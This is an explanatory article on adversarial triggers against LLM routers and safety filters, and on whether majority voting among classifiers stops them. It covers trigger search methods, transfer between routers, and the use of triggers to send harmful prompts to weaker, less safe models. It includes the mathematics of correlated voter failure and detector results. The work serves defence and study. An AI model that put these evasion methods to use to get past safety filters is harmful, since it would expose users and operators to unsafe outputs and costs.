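# Majority voting across routers and classifiers as a defence against transferable adversarial triggers

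## What are routers, triggers and voting defences?

Operators of large language models often place a small classifier in front of them. A router is a classifier that picks which of several models will answer a query, and a safety filter is one that blocks inputs that look harmful. An attacker can sometimes reverse such a classifier's decision by adding a short string, called a trigger, to the input. The same trigger often works on other classifiers it was not designed for. Majority voting is a proposed defence in which the operator runs several classifiers on every input and follows the majority decision, hoping that no single trigger will fool most of them.

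### How a router decides

Routers exist because language models differ so much in price. When *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) described the problem, a million output tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $75 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and $1.25 from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. A router aims to save money by sending easy queries to the cheaper model, called the weak model, and hard ones to the more expensive and capable strong model, which answers them better. It chooses before either model has written anything, so it has to rely on the text of the query, which the user controls.

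The usual rule is short. A scoring function S turns the query q into a number, and the system compares that number with a threshold τ:

send q to the strong model if S(q) ≥ τ, and to the weak model otherwise.

In RouteLLM, the score estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Raising the threshold τ sends fewer queries to the strong model and lowers the cost.

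To set τ, the operator scores a sample of ordinary queries, decides what share of them the budget allows the strong model to handle, and picks the threshold that this share of the scores exceeds. The documentation of LMSYS's *RouteLLM*, the open-source release of these routers, gives an example in which sending about half of all queries to GPT-4 requires a threshold of 0.11593 for one of the routers. The threshold has to be recalibrated for each router and each kind of traffic. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also aimed for an even split, and their thresholds for four routers ranged from 0.11 to 0.51 on the same set of questions. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) applied thresholds calibrated on chat queries to exam questions and school mathematics, and about 98% of the queries went to the strong model. Calibration therefore controls cost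 only on average, and only for traffic that resembles the sample. It does not limit the number of expensive calls when someone writes queries designed to score high.

In 2024, the savings from routing depended on the type of question. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best router that Ong and colleagues trained kept 95% of GPT-4's measured quality while sending GPT-4 only 14% of the queries. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the best router had to send GPT-4 54% of the queries to reach the same level. Routing has since moved into mainstream products such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a built-in router.

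A safety filter works like a router, but it scores an input for harm or signs of tampering and blocks the input if the score crosses a threshold. An attacker therefore tries to keep the score on the harmless side. In setting the threshold, the filter's operator balances missed attacks against false alarms, while a router's operator balances quality against cost. One filter that Shafran and colleagues tried measures perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. With the threshold at 55, it caught 97% of the manipulated queries in one test and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones, but it caught none at the same threshold after the attackers took perplexity into account.

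### The four RouteLLM routers

Ong and colleagues trained four routers and published the code and trained parameters, so later work on attacks has relied on the same four. The main training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The team added comparisons judged by GPT-4 and exam questions with known answers.

- Similarity-weighted ranking gives past comparisons more weight the more closely their prompts resemble the new query, fits a strength for each model to the weighted results, and turns the difference between the two strengths into a win probability.
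- Matrix factorisation, a technique borrowed from recommendation systems, represents the query and each model as lists of numbers, combines them into a quality score for each model, and turns the difference between the scores into a probability.
- The BERT classifier uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to condense the query into one list of numbers, from which a final layer computes the win probability.
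- The fine-tuned language model, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, reads the query inside an instruction and gives its verdict as the next token, and the probabilities of the possible tokens supply the score.

Descriptions of the fine-tuned language model differ. Ong and colleagues describe tokens that stand for the outcome of a comparison (a win for either side, or a tie). Zhang and colleagues describe a rating from 1 to 5 for the weak model's expected answer, and calculate the strong model's win probability as one minus the probability of a rating of 4 or 5. An attacker needs only a number and a threshold, and both versions have them.

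### Triggers and how attackers find them

A trigger is a short string that an attacker adds to an input to change a classifier's decision. Shafran and colleagues put theirs in front of the query and call it a "confounder gadget". A universal trigger works on many inputs, so the attacker has to search for it only once and can then reuse it.

The search starts from an arbitrary string, makes a small change, scores the result, keeps the change if the score has risen, and repeats until the score stops rising. For the slowest of the four routers, this took Shafran and colleagues about half an hour on one graphics processor. To get a universal trigger, they ran the search with no query attached. Many queries lowered the score when added after the trigger, but the trigger's own score was so high that the two together still outscored the query alone, usually by enough to cross the threshold.

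Triggers found this way tend to be gibberish. Shafran and colleagues tried plain instructions telling the router to treat a query as difficult, but these mostly failed. Readable triggers can still work, however. Zhang and colleagues had a language model summarise what hard queries have in common and write a trigger from the summary. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, these triggers changed the decision for 41% of the queries that the fine-tuned language model had sent to the weak model, and for 90% of those that the BERT classifier had sent there. A defence that only detects garbled text would miss these triggers.

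Those percentages are attack success rates: the share of inputs, decided correctly before the attack, whose decision the trigger changes as the attacker wants. For an attack that aims at the strong model, the calculation takes the original routing as the correct one:

attack success rate = (number of queries with S(q) < τ and S(t + q) ≥ τ) / (number of queries with S(q) < τ),

where t + q is the query with the trigger attached. The denominator can be small. In the MT Bench test by Shafran and colleagues, similarity-weighted ranking already sent 81% of the 72 questions to the strong model before any attack, so its success rate of 100% rests on about 14 questions. Nor does the rate depend on how far the score moved. On GSM8K, a trigger that raised the average score of similarity-weighted ranking by only 1.6 percentage points rerouted 89.6% of the eligible queries in the experiments of Zhang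 and colleagues. Against matrix factorisation the average rise was 87 points and the success rate 99.2%. Where a router's scores crowd together near the threshold, a nudge is enough.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs. Researchers define these terms differently. Shafran and colleagues call their search white-box when they run it on the target itself. Zhang and colleagues call the same search "gray-box" because it uses only the router's scores, and they reserve "white-box" for attacks that use gradients (internal quantities that indicate how each change to the input would shift the output).

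A black-box attacker can develop a trigger on a surrogate, a system the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The trigger transfers if it also changes the target's decision. In the black-box experiments on the four routers, the attacker sent nothing to the target before the attack itself, so an operator would have had no suspicious probes to notice.

### What an attacker wants from a router

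An attacker may push easy queries to the strong model to sabotage the operator by raising its costs, or to save money. Suppose an application charges X per query and a direct call to the strong model costs a larger amount, Y. The application is profitable only while most queries go to the weak model. A customer who attaches a trigger to every query saves Y − X per query compared with calling the strong model directly. On the commercial router Unify, triggers that Shafran and colleagues had made for other routers raised the cost of 72 questions from $0.13 to about $0.22.

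An attacker can also do the reverse and lower answer quality, using a trigger that sends hard queries to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues measured this on GSM8K with a strong model that scored 58 and a weak one that scored 14. A trigger against the matrix-factorisation router cut the whole system's score from 38.0 to 15.1. In their scenario, the attacker must intercept other people's queries on the way to the router. Since such an attacker could just as well rewrite the question, this aim is the least convincing as a threat in its own right.

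The third aim is to reach a model with weaker safeguards, and here the attacker is a user with a harmful request. On Zhang and colleagues' 250 harmful prompts, the strong model gave a harmful answer to 10.4% and the weak model to 76%. A trigger against the matrix-factorisation router raised the system's rate of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report that a short everyday phrase in front of a harmful request was enough to make GPT-5's router select a less secure model. Kassem et al. (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found that a router based on BERT sent jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) to weaker models even without a trigger.

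Raising cost requires a higher score, while the other two aims require a lower one, which is often harder to achieve. With the fine-tuned language model on GSM8K, the score-based search rerouted 85.8% of eligible queries upwards and only 10.4% downwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the trigger, a string of rare words that makes almost any query look more complex.

### The idea of a vote

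In a voting defence, several routers or filters (the voters) each decide on the same input, and the system combines their decisions. Each voter applies its own threshold first, so their scores need not be on the same scale. The argument for the defence is that attackers find triggers by exploiting the peculiarities of one scoring function, and a function with a different design should have different peculiarities. A string that fools one voter should therefore fail on the others. If a trigger fools only the voter it was made for, a group of three still decides correctly by two to one.

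The defence then depends on how often the same triggered input fools several voters. A trigger that transfers fools both the surrogate and the target, and this joint failure is common enough among the four RouteLLM routers that Zhang and colleagues got almost no protection from a majority vote of all four.

A majority is only one way to combine the decisions. Four rules recur in the literature on voting and ensembles:

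- Majority: the group takes the decision that more than half of the voters reach; with an even number of voters it also needs a rule for ties.
- Unanimity: the group takes a given action, such as calling the strong model, only if every voter chooses it.
- Veto by any voter: one objection is enough to stop an action, as when an input has to pass every filter.
- Random choice of one voter: for each input the system draws one voter at random and follows its decision.

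A unanimity rule requires all voters to agree to an action, which gives each of them a veto over it. The rule must therefore specify the action. For example, if four routers must all agree before a query goes to the strong model, an attacker who wants to run up costs has to fool every router that would have chosen the weak model, but an attacker who wants the query sent to the weak model needs to fool only one.

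Voting also makes each query slower and more expensive. Shafran and colleagues point out that a defence defeats the purpose of routing if it costs about as much per query as the strong model. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per decision for the BERT classifier, 0.21 for the fine-tuned language model, 1.66 for matrix factorisation and 8.00 for similarity-weighted ranking. At those speeds, a vote that waits for all four would delay every answer by at least eight seconds, even if the routers ran in parallel. Choosing one voter at random avoids most of the expense, since only that voter has to run.

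## When does a majority vote lower an attack's success rate, and when does it raise it?

The effect of a majority vote depends on how often a trigger fools each voter alone and how often voters fail together. If the voters fail independently, the vote lowers the attack success rate when the trigger fools each voter less than half the time, and raises it when the trigger fools each voter more than half the time. Voting usually helps less when voters tend to fail together, and in the worst case three such voters do worse than one, even against a weak trigger.

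### The formula for independent voters

Suppose a group has an odd number of voters, n = 2k + 1, so that there are no ties and k + 1 votes make a majority. With three voters, k is 1 and a majority is two. Suppose also that every voter decides an input correctly before the attack, that a trigger then fools each voter with probability p, and that the voters fail independently, meaning that knowing whether the trigger fooled one voter does not change the odds for the others.

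Pick any j of the n voters. The chance that the trigger fools exactly these and no others is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, because under independence the separate probabilities multiply. There are C(n, j) = n! / (j!(n − j)!) ways to pick j voters. The attack succeeds whenever j is k + 1 or more, so the chance F that the majority fails is

F = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k + 1 to n.

For three voters the sum has two terms, 3p²(1 − p) for the three ways of fooling exactly two voters and p³ for fooling all three. At p = 0.3 they are 0.189 and 0.027, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.216, down from 0.3 against a single voter. At p = 0.9 they are 0.243 and 0.729, which makes 0.972, and the attacker does better against the group than against one voter. Subtracting p from the formula shows where the change happens:

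F − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

For any p between 0 and 1 the first two factors are positive, so the sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half. Adding more voters strengthens the effect in both directions:

| Chance of fooling one voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
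| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The top half of the table is an instance of a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near each voter's probability of being right as the group grows. By the same reasoning, if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, every added pair of voters brings the majority closer to certain error.

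The value of p depends on the trigger as well as on the voters, whereas Condorcet's model gives each juror a fixed competence. A router may resist one trigger nine times in ten and fail against another nine times in ten, so a majority vote among the same three voters can lower the first attack's success rate and raise the second's.

Nor will p be the same for every voter. With three independent voters that a trigger fools with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the majority fails with probability

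F = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

If three voters fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other two 40% of the time, their majority vote fails 20.8% of the time. The vote is more robust than either weaker voter, but it fails about twice as often as the best one. An operator who knew which voter was best against the coming attack would use that voter alone. The case for a vote is therefore stronger when the voters are about equally robust, or when nobody can tell in advance which will be the most robust.

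### What changes when voters fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, so a lying witness can mislead them all. Similarly, two routers on separate machines still read the same triggered query, and they may have learned from the same training data.

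We can work out how much damage dependence between voters can do without knowing its form. Suppose again that the trigger fools each of n = 2k + 1 voters on a share p of the inputs. The average number of wrong votes per input is then np, because averages add even when the voters' failures are related.

Every input on which the majority fails uses up at least k + 1 wrong votes. If F is the share of such inputs, then (k + 1)F cannot exceed np, and so

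F ≤ min(1, np / (k + 1)).

The lower bound comes from asking how many wrong votes the group can absorb. An input on which the majority holds can contain at most k of them, and an input on which it fails can contain at most n. So np ≤ k(1 − F) + nF. Since n − k = k + 1, the right-hand side equals k + (k + 1)F, which gives

F ≥ max(0, (np − k) / (k + 1)).

With three voters and p = 0.3, the majority can fail on anything from none of the inputs to 45% of them. Over 100 inputs there are 90 wrong votes in total, 30 from each voter, and the result depends entirely on how they are distributed:

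| How the failures fall | No voter fooled | One fooled | Two fooled | Three fooled | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same input | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 34.3 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 2.7 | 21.6 |
| Always all three together | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always exactly two together | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Three identical voters are only as robust as one, which is why the third row shows 30. In the last row, the attack succeeds more often than it would against a single voter, although each of the three voters is exactly as robust as before. The attacker needs only two wrong votes on an input, so when all three voters fail together, the third wrong vote is unnecessary and can't help the attack succeed on another input. In the last row, the three voters never all fail on the same input.

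In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) derived upper and lower limits on the accuracy of a majority vote. They called the arrangements of votes that produce these limits the "pattern of success" and the "pattern of failure". If a trigger fools each voter on a proportion p = 0.3 of inputs, its maximum success rate against the vote rises with the size of the group, from 0.45 for three voters to 0.50 for five and 0.54 for nine, and approaches 2p, or 0.6. Voting helps little against a strong trigger. At p = 0.9, a three-voter majority fails on at least 85% of inputs even in the best arrangement.

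Bad arrangements are also fairly numerous. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers could each label six out of ten objects correctly. The majority was more accurate than three independent classifiers would be in 12 of them, exactly as accurate as one classifier in 11, and less accurate than one in 5. With 100 objects, the vote did worse than a single classifier in 31% of the 36,151 arrangements. These are counts of possibilities, and the paper says nobody knows which of them real classifiers tend to produce. The most favourable ones are probably rare. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, judged that classifiers whose errors tend to fall on different objects are very unlikely in real problems.

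### Why an attacker aims for a bare majority

An attacker needs to fool only two of three voters to change a majority decision, and any effort spent on the third is wasted. The attacker therefore has a reason to cause exactly two wrong votes, while nothing in particular pushes accidental errors into that pattern.

Suppose an attacker has three triggers: one reliably fools voters A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. If the attacker uses each on a third of the inputs, each voter is fooled on two thirds of the inputs, but the majority vote is wrong on all of them. This 100% success rate is the upper bound at p = 2/3, and the attacker reaches it without a trigger that fools all three voters.

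A weaker attacker may be able to fool two of the three voters on only 45% of inputs, spread evenly over the three pairs. Each voter then fails on 30% of inputs, as in the last row of the table. An operator who knows only that each voter fails on 30% of inputs therefore can't assume that the group will fail on 21.6%.

Measuring how often triggers transfer between pairs of voters helps, but it does not settle the matter either. For any three voters, dependent or not, the majority fails with probability

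F = q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₂₃ − 2r,

where q₁₂ is the chance that voters 1 and 2 both fail on an input, and likewise for the other pairs, while r is the chance that all three fail. (An input that fools all three appears in each of the three pair counts, so the formula takes it off twice.) The ten-object example of Kuncheva and colleagues shows how much r matters. In three of their 28 arrangements, every pair of classifiers made joint errors on exactly two objects. The majority was wrong on six objects in one of these, on four in another and on two in the last, because all three classifiers erred together on zero, one and two objects respectively. With the pair counts fixed, more failures of all three at once mean fewer failures of the majority. An operator has to count the inputs on which the majority fails, since no set of pairwise figures can stand in for that number.

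### How ordinary correlation limits larger groups

Most groups of voters will fall somewhere between failing independently and failing identically. Suppose a trigger fools each voter with probability 0.9 on one kind of query, which makes up a quarter of inputs, and with probability 0.1 on the rest. Within each kind, the voters fail independently. Each voter's overall failure rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as before.

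A vote of three now fails on 0.25 × 0.972 + 0.75 × 0.028 = 26.4% of inputs, compared with 21.6% under full independence. Nine voters reduce the rate to about 25%, and adding more will not bring it below that, because each addition makes the majority more likely to fail on the vulnerable quarter of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general result: when voters share circumstances that can mislead them, the accuracy of a growing group approaches the probability that the circumstances are not misleading (with half weight for circumstances that point neither way), and stays below certainty.

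*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. In its mathematical model, a shared factor influences all the voters, and some error remains however large the committee grows. After calibration on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks, the mathematical model predicted losses on items not used in the calibration, so the plateau is not just theoretical.

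A common shorthand expresses the loss as an effective number of voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives it as

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters (0 for independent voters and 1 for identical ones). At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes fluctuates from input to input. It does not give the majority's failure rate, which also depends on how often three or more voters fail together, so it is a warning about diminishing returns and no substitute for a test.

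### Evidence that separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority output. Proponents hoped that people working apart would make different mistakes. Interest faded outside safety-critical work because each extra version cost as much as the first, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply.

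Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program that had itself gone through several million tests.

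Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply about 127 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared classroom does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall.

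Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

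The experiment was limited to one small program, written by students. It also counted a failure whenever any of 241 outputs was wrong. Most of these outputs were intermediate results, so two programs that failed together did not necessarily reach the same wrong launch decision. The paper claims only that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Proponents of N-version programming still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, supported the wider point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software demands.

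Language models show the same tendency on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on the other, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice. Every pair in the larger group was above the random level, as were 97.5% of pairs in the smaller one.

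Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An operator who assembles a group from the best available models may therefore be choosing the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

This measure is less useful for routers and filters, because they usually choose between two options, and two voters that are both wrong then always give the same answer. For them, it matters more how often both voters are wrong, which Kim and colleagues designed their measure to exclude. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an older study, comes closer to measuring this. It found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Even if every model had been wrong on four questions in five, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions.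 A faulty answer key could explain some of the 160, since it would make every model look wrong.

Two papers from 2026 show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, so the vote often missed a correct answer that was present in the group. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, though weaker members would also have pulled the vote's accuracy below that of the best model. Weaker members are less of a complication in *SLMJury* (2026), which formed all ten possible juries of three from its five best judges, small language models that checked other models' answers. The best jury scored 89.61%, which was 0.06 points above the best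 single judge, and the worst scored 88.82%.

### Accidental errors and errors that an attacker searches for

These studies are good evidence against assuming that voters fail independently, but weaker evidence about triggers, because nobody was looking for inputs that would make the voters fail. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and the exam writers were not trying to defeat a particular group of models.

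Correlated mistakes on exams do not prove that triggers transfer, and could overstate or understate how often they do. Models that share a misconception about Colombian law may react differently to a string of gibberish. Similarly, two routers might misjudge the same hard queries but be vulnerable to different added strings.

A low failure rate on random inputs offers little assurance against an attacker, who can choose the input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures occurred in only 0.13% of the tests, which might be tolerable in ordinary use, but someone who could find those inputs and submit them at will would succeed every time. In the terms of the jury theorems, circumstances are only occasionally misleading by accident, but an attacker tries to make them misleading on every input.

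Searching through many candidate triggers also weakens the protection that independent voters would give. If three voters are independent and each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of fooling any given voter on some input, a candidate fools a majority with probability 0.028, almost three quarters less than the probability of fooling a single voter. But an attacker who can test candidates on copies of the voters can try many. If the candidates also succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. The vote raises the expected number of attempts from 10 to about 36. This increase matters if every attempt is slow or visible to the operator, but it is trivial if the attacker can search privately for a single universal trigger.

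## What happened when four language-model routers voted?

A majority vote of the four RouteLLM routers gave almost no protection in a January 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The triggers changed individual routers' decisions on 86% to 100% of queries, and the majority's decision on 99% or 100%. At such high success rates, the vote would have failed even if the routers had failed independently. Rates from other experiments suggest that voting can help against weaker triggers, but the benefit depends on which router the attacker used as a surrogate and, with four voters, on how ties are resolved.

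### The test and its result

Zhang and colleagues started with 38,547 open-ended questions, mostly from real users. They scored every question with all four routers and kept the 11,557 that scored in the lower half on every router. All four routers would normally send these simple queries to the weak model, and the attacker tries to raise costs by moving them to the strong one.

The test used three kinds of trigger:

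- Score-based triggers come from the trial-and-error search described earlier.
- Gradient-based triggers come from a search that also uses a router's internals. This method works directly on only some designs, so the team made all of these triggers on the fine-tuned language model and then tried them on the other three routers as well.
- Readable triggers are the ones that a language model, here GPT-4o, writes from a summary of hard queries. This attacker supposedly knows nothing about the target. In the experiment, however, the four target routers themselves picked out the hard queries that GPT-4o summarised.

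The team began each query with one of ten test triggers of the given kind, chosen at random each time. The percentages below are attack success rates.

| | Score-based | Readable | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 92 | 98 | 88 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking alone | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned language model alone | 86 | 93 | 100 |
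| Majority vote of all four | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The vote did better than a single router in only one comparison. Against score-based triggers, it failed on 99% of queries, while the BERT classifier failed on 100%. For an operator using only the fine-tuned language model, adding the other three routers would have raised the success rate of score-based triggers from 86% to 99%.

### Why the vote failed

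Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to transfer, arguing that a joint decision cannot stop triggers that work on different routers. The gradient-based triggers are the best evidence for this, because the team made them on one router and they fooled the other three on 88% to 100% of queries. The readable triggers are weaker evidence, because the team used all four routers to make them.

Transfer was less complete on other questions. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, score-based triggers made for matrix factorisation or similarity-weighted ranking worked well on every router except the fine-tuned language model. The BERT classifier was the easiest target, and triggers made for any of the other routers succeeded against it more than 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested six groups of triggers on every combination of four routers and three benchmarks. Most groups succeeded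 more than 60% of the time in over half of the twelve combinations, but the results varied considerably between targets.

For the vote to fail, it is enough that one trigger has a high success rate on each router separately. The routers do not also have to fail on the same queries. To see this, suppose that they fail independently at the rates in the score-based column, and that the attacker needs three of the four votes. The trigger always fools the BERT classifier, so the vote holds only if at least two of the other three routers resist. Matrix factorisation resists on 8% of queries, similarity-weighted ranking on 4% and the fine-tuned language model on 14%. The chance that at least two of them resist the same query is

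(0.08 × 0.04 × 0.86) + (0.08 × 0.96 × 0.14) + (0.92 × 0.04 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.04 × 0.14) ≈ 0.019.

The attack would therefore succeed on about 98% of queries if the routers were uncorrelated. For the readable and gradient-based triggers, the same calculation gives 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate these figures, which are derived here from their published rates. They hold only if the same triggers produced all four rates in a column. That is certain for the gradient-based triggers and likely for the score-based ones, since the paper gives the same figure for the vote whichever router it is compared with.

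More varied routers would not have stopped the attack either, if each had remained as easy to fool. A majority resists a score-based trigger only when at least two of the three remaining routers do, and one of them must be matrix factorisation or similarity-weighted ranking. These routers resist on 8% and 4% of queries, respectively, so a majority can resist on at most 12%, however the failures are distributed, and the attack would succeed on at least 88%.

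The measured 99% is also little evidence of whether the routers tend to fail together. Zhang and colleagues do not state how a two-against-two vote is resolved. If the routers failed independently, the attack would succeed 98% of the time with ties going to the weak model, and almost 100% of the time with ties going to the strong model. The measured value lies between these two figures.

### Other defences in the same test

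Zhang and colleagues compared the vote with three existing filters and with RerouteGuard, a detector of their own.

A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, cut the success rate of gradient-based triggers to 6–9% and of score-based triggers to 27–34%. It stopped no readable triggers. The published accuracy figures imply that it also blocked about one ordinary query in seven.

The other two filters are small models from Meta. Prompt-Guard, which screens for jailbreaks and injected instructions, held every attack's success rate to 11% or less, but only by flagging nearly all ordinary queries too. Llama-Guard, which screens for unsafe content, let through about half of the attacks and flagged ordinary queries about as often as triggered ones. This is understandable, since putting a trigger in front of a harmless question doesn't make the question unsafe.

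RerouteGuard detects triggers by comparing queries. During training, a language model turns two queries into lists of numbers, and a small classifier uses the lists to predict whether the queries are of the same kind (both ordinary or both triggered) or different kinds. Some training pairs consist of a query and the same query with a trigger attached, so the classifier has to rely on the trigger instead of the topic. The detector then compares each new query with four ordinary queries and blocks it if the classifier labels at least three of the pairs "different". This is also a majority vote, but all four votes come from one model, and a tie lets the query through.

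With the detector in place, all three attacks had a success rate of 0% on every router. Training on pairs of queries seems to matter, because a classifier trained on single queries wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary exam questions and mathematics problems. The full detector's average false-positive rate was low, although the paper gives it as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The detector was right on 96% of the 11,421 queries that all four routers rated as hard, so it would have blocked about 4% of the queries that most need the strong model.

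RerouteGuard, the detector, had an advantage because it was trained on 30 triggers from each of the three attacks, while a vote needs no examples of the attack. The ten test triggers were not in its training data, but they were produced by the same methods. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well RerouteGuard would detect a kind of trigger it wasn't trained on.

Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector and searches for triggers that fool both it and the router. The score-based search still failed completely, though the team tried only one way of weighting the two goals. The gradient-based search succeeded on 26% of queries with matrix factorisation, 27% with similarity-weighted ranking, 31% with the fine-tuned language model and 32% with the BERT classifier. Without the detector, the same triggers succeeded on 86% to 99%. The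 trained detector therefore still stopped most attacks by an informed attacker, whereas majority voting failed even against attackers who weren't trying to beat it.

### Easy queries and an unclear test set

The vote may have been tested under conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. On the simple queries, the readable triggers fooled the matrix factorisation router 98% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% on the three standard benchmarks (exam questions, school mathematics and open-ended questions). Zhang and colleagues report the vote's results only for the simple queries, so it is unclear how it would have done on the benchmarks.

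It is also unclear which queries the test contained. The paper describes splitting the 11,557 simple queries 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, which would leave about 1,156 for the test. But it lists 7,712 test items for each attack, half ordinary and half triggered, which makes 3,856 different queries. That is almost exactly a tenth of the original 38,547, so the test queries may have come from the unfiltered collection.

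The vote would still fail, because the attack success rates are too high for the choice of queries to matter much. But the choice would affect how the rates can be combined. Each router's rate counts only the queries it sent to the weak model before the attack. If all four routers rated every test query as simple, the four rates describe the same queries. If the test included harder queries, each rate describes a somewhat different set, and the calculation for independent voters is only approximate.

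### How a tie can decide the outcome

With four voters, a two-two split is common unless the attack almost always succeeds or almost always fails. The tie rule therefore has a large effect, and whether it helps the attacker depends on the attacker's aim. If ties go to the strong model, an attacker who wants to raise costs needs only two votes, while one who wants to reach the less secure weak model needs three.

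The size of this effect can be estimated from the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for readable triggers. The last two columns are calculations that assume independent failures, and all figures are percentages.

| Attack | BERT | Matrix factorisation | Similarity-weighted ranking | Fine-tuned language model | Vote, ties to weak model | Vote, ties to strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
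| Raising cost on GSM8K | 90 | 63 | 79 | 41 | 63 | 93 |
| Sending harmful prompts to the weak model | 14 | 63 | 10 | 36 | 35 | 6 |

For harmful prompts, attacks on a single router succeed 31% of the time on average. A vote that sends ties to the strong model would cut this to 6%, and one that sends ties to the weak model would raise it to 35%. An operator who mainly fears unsafe answers would send ties to the strong model, but on the mathematics problems that would let the cost-raising attack succeed 93% of the time instead of 63%. An odd number of voters avoids ties, but it also prevents the operator from favouring one side in this way.

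These estimates assume that all four routers originally decided against the attacker. In both experiments, the thresholds sent about half of the prompts to each model, but the four routers did not necessarily choose the same half. If one router already sends a harmful prompt to the weak model, the attacker has one fewer vote to change, so the success rate over all prompts could be higher than the table suggests.

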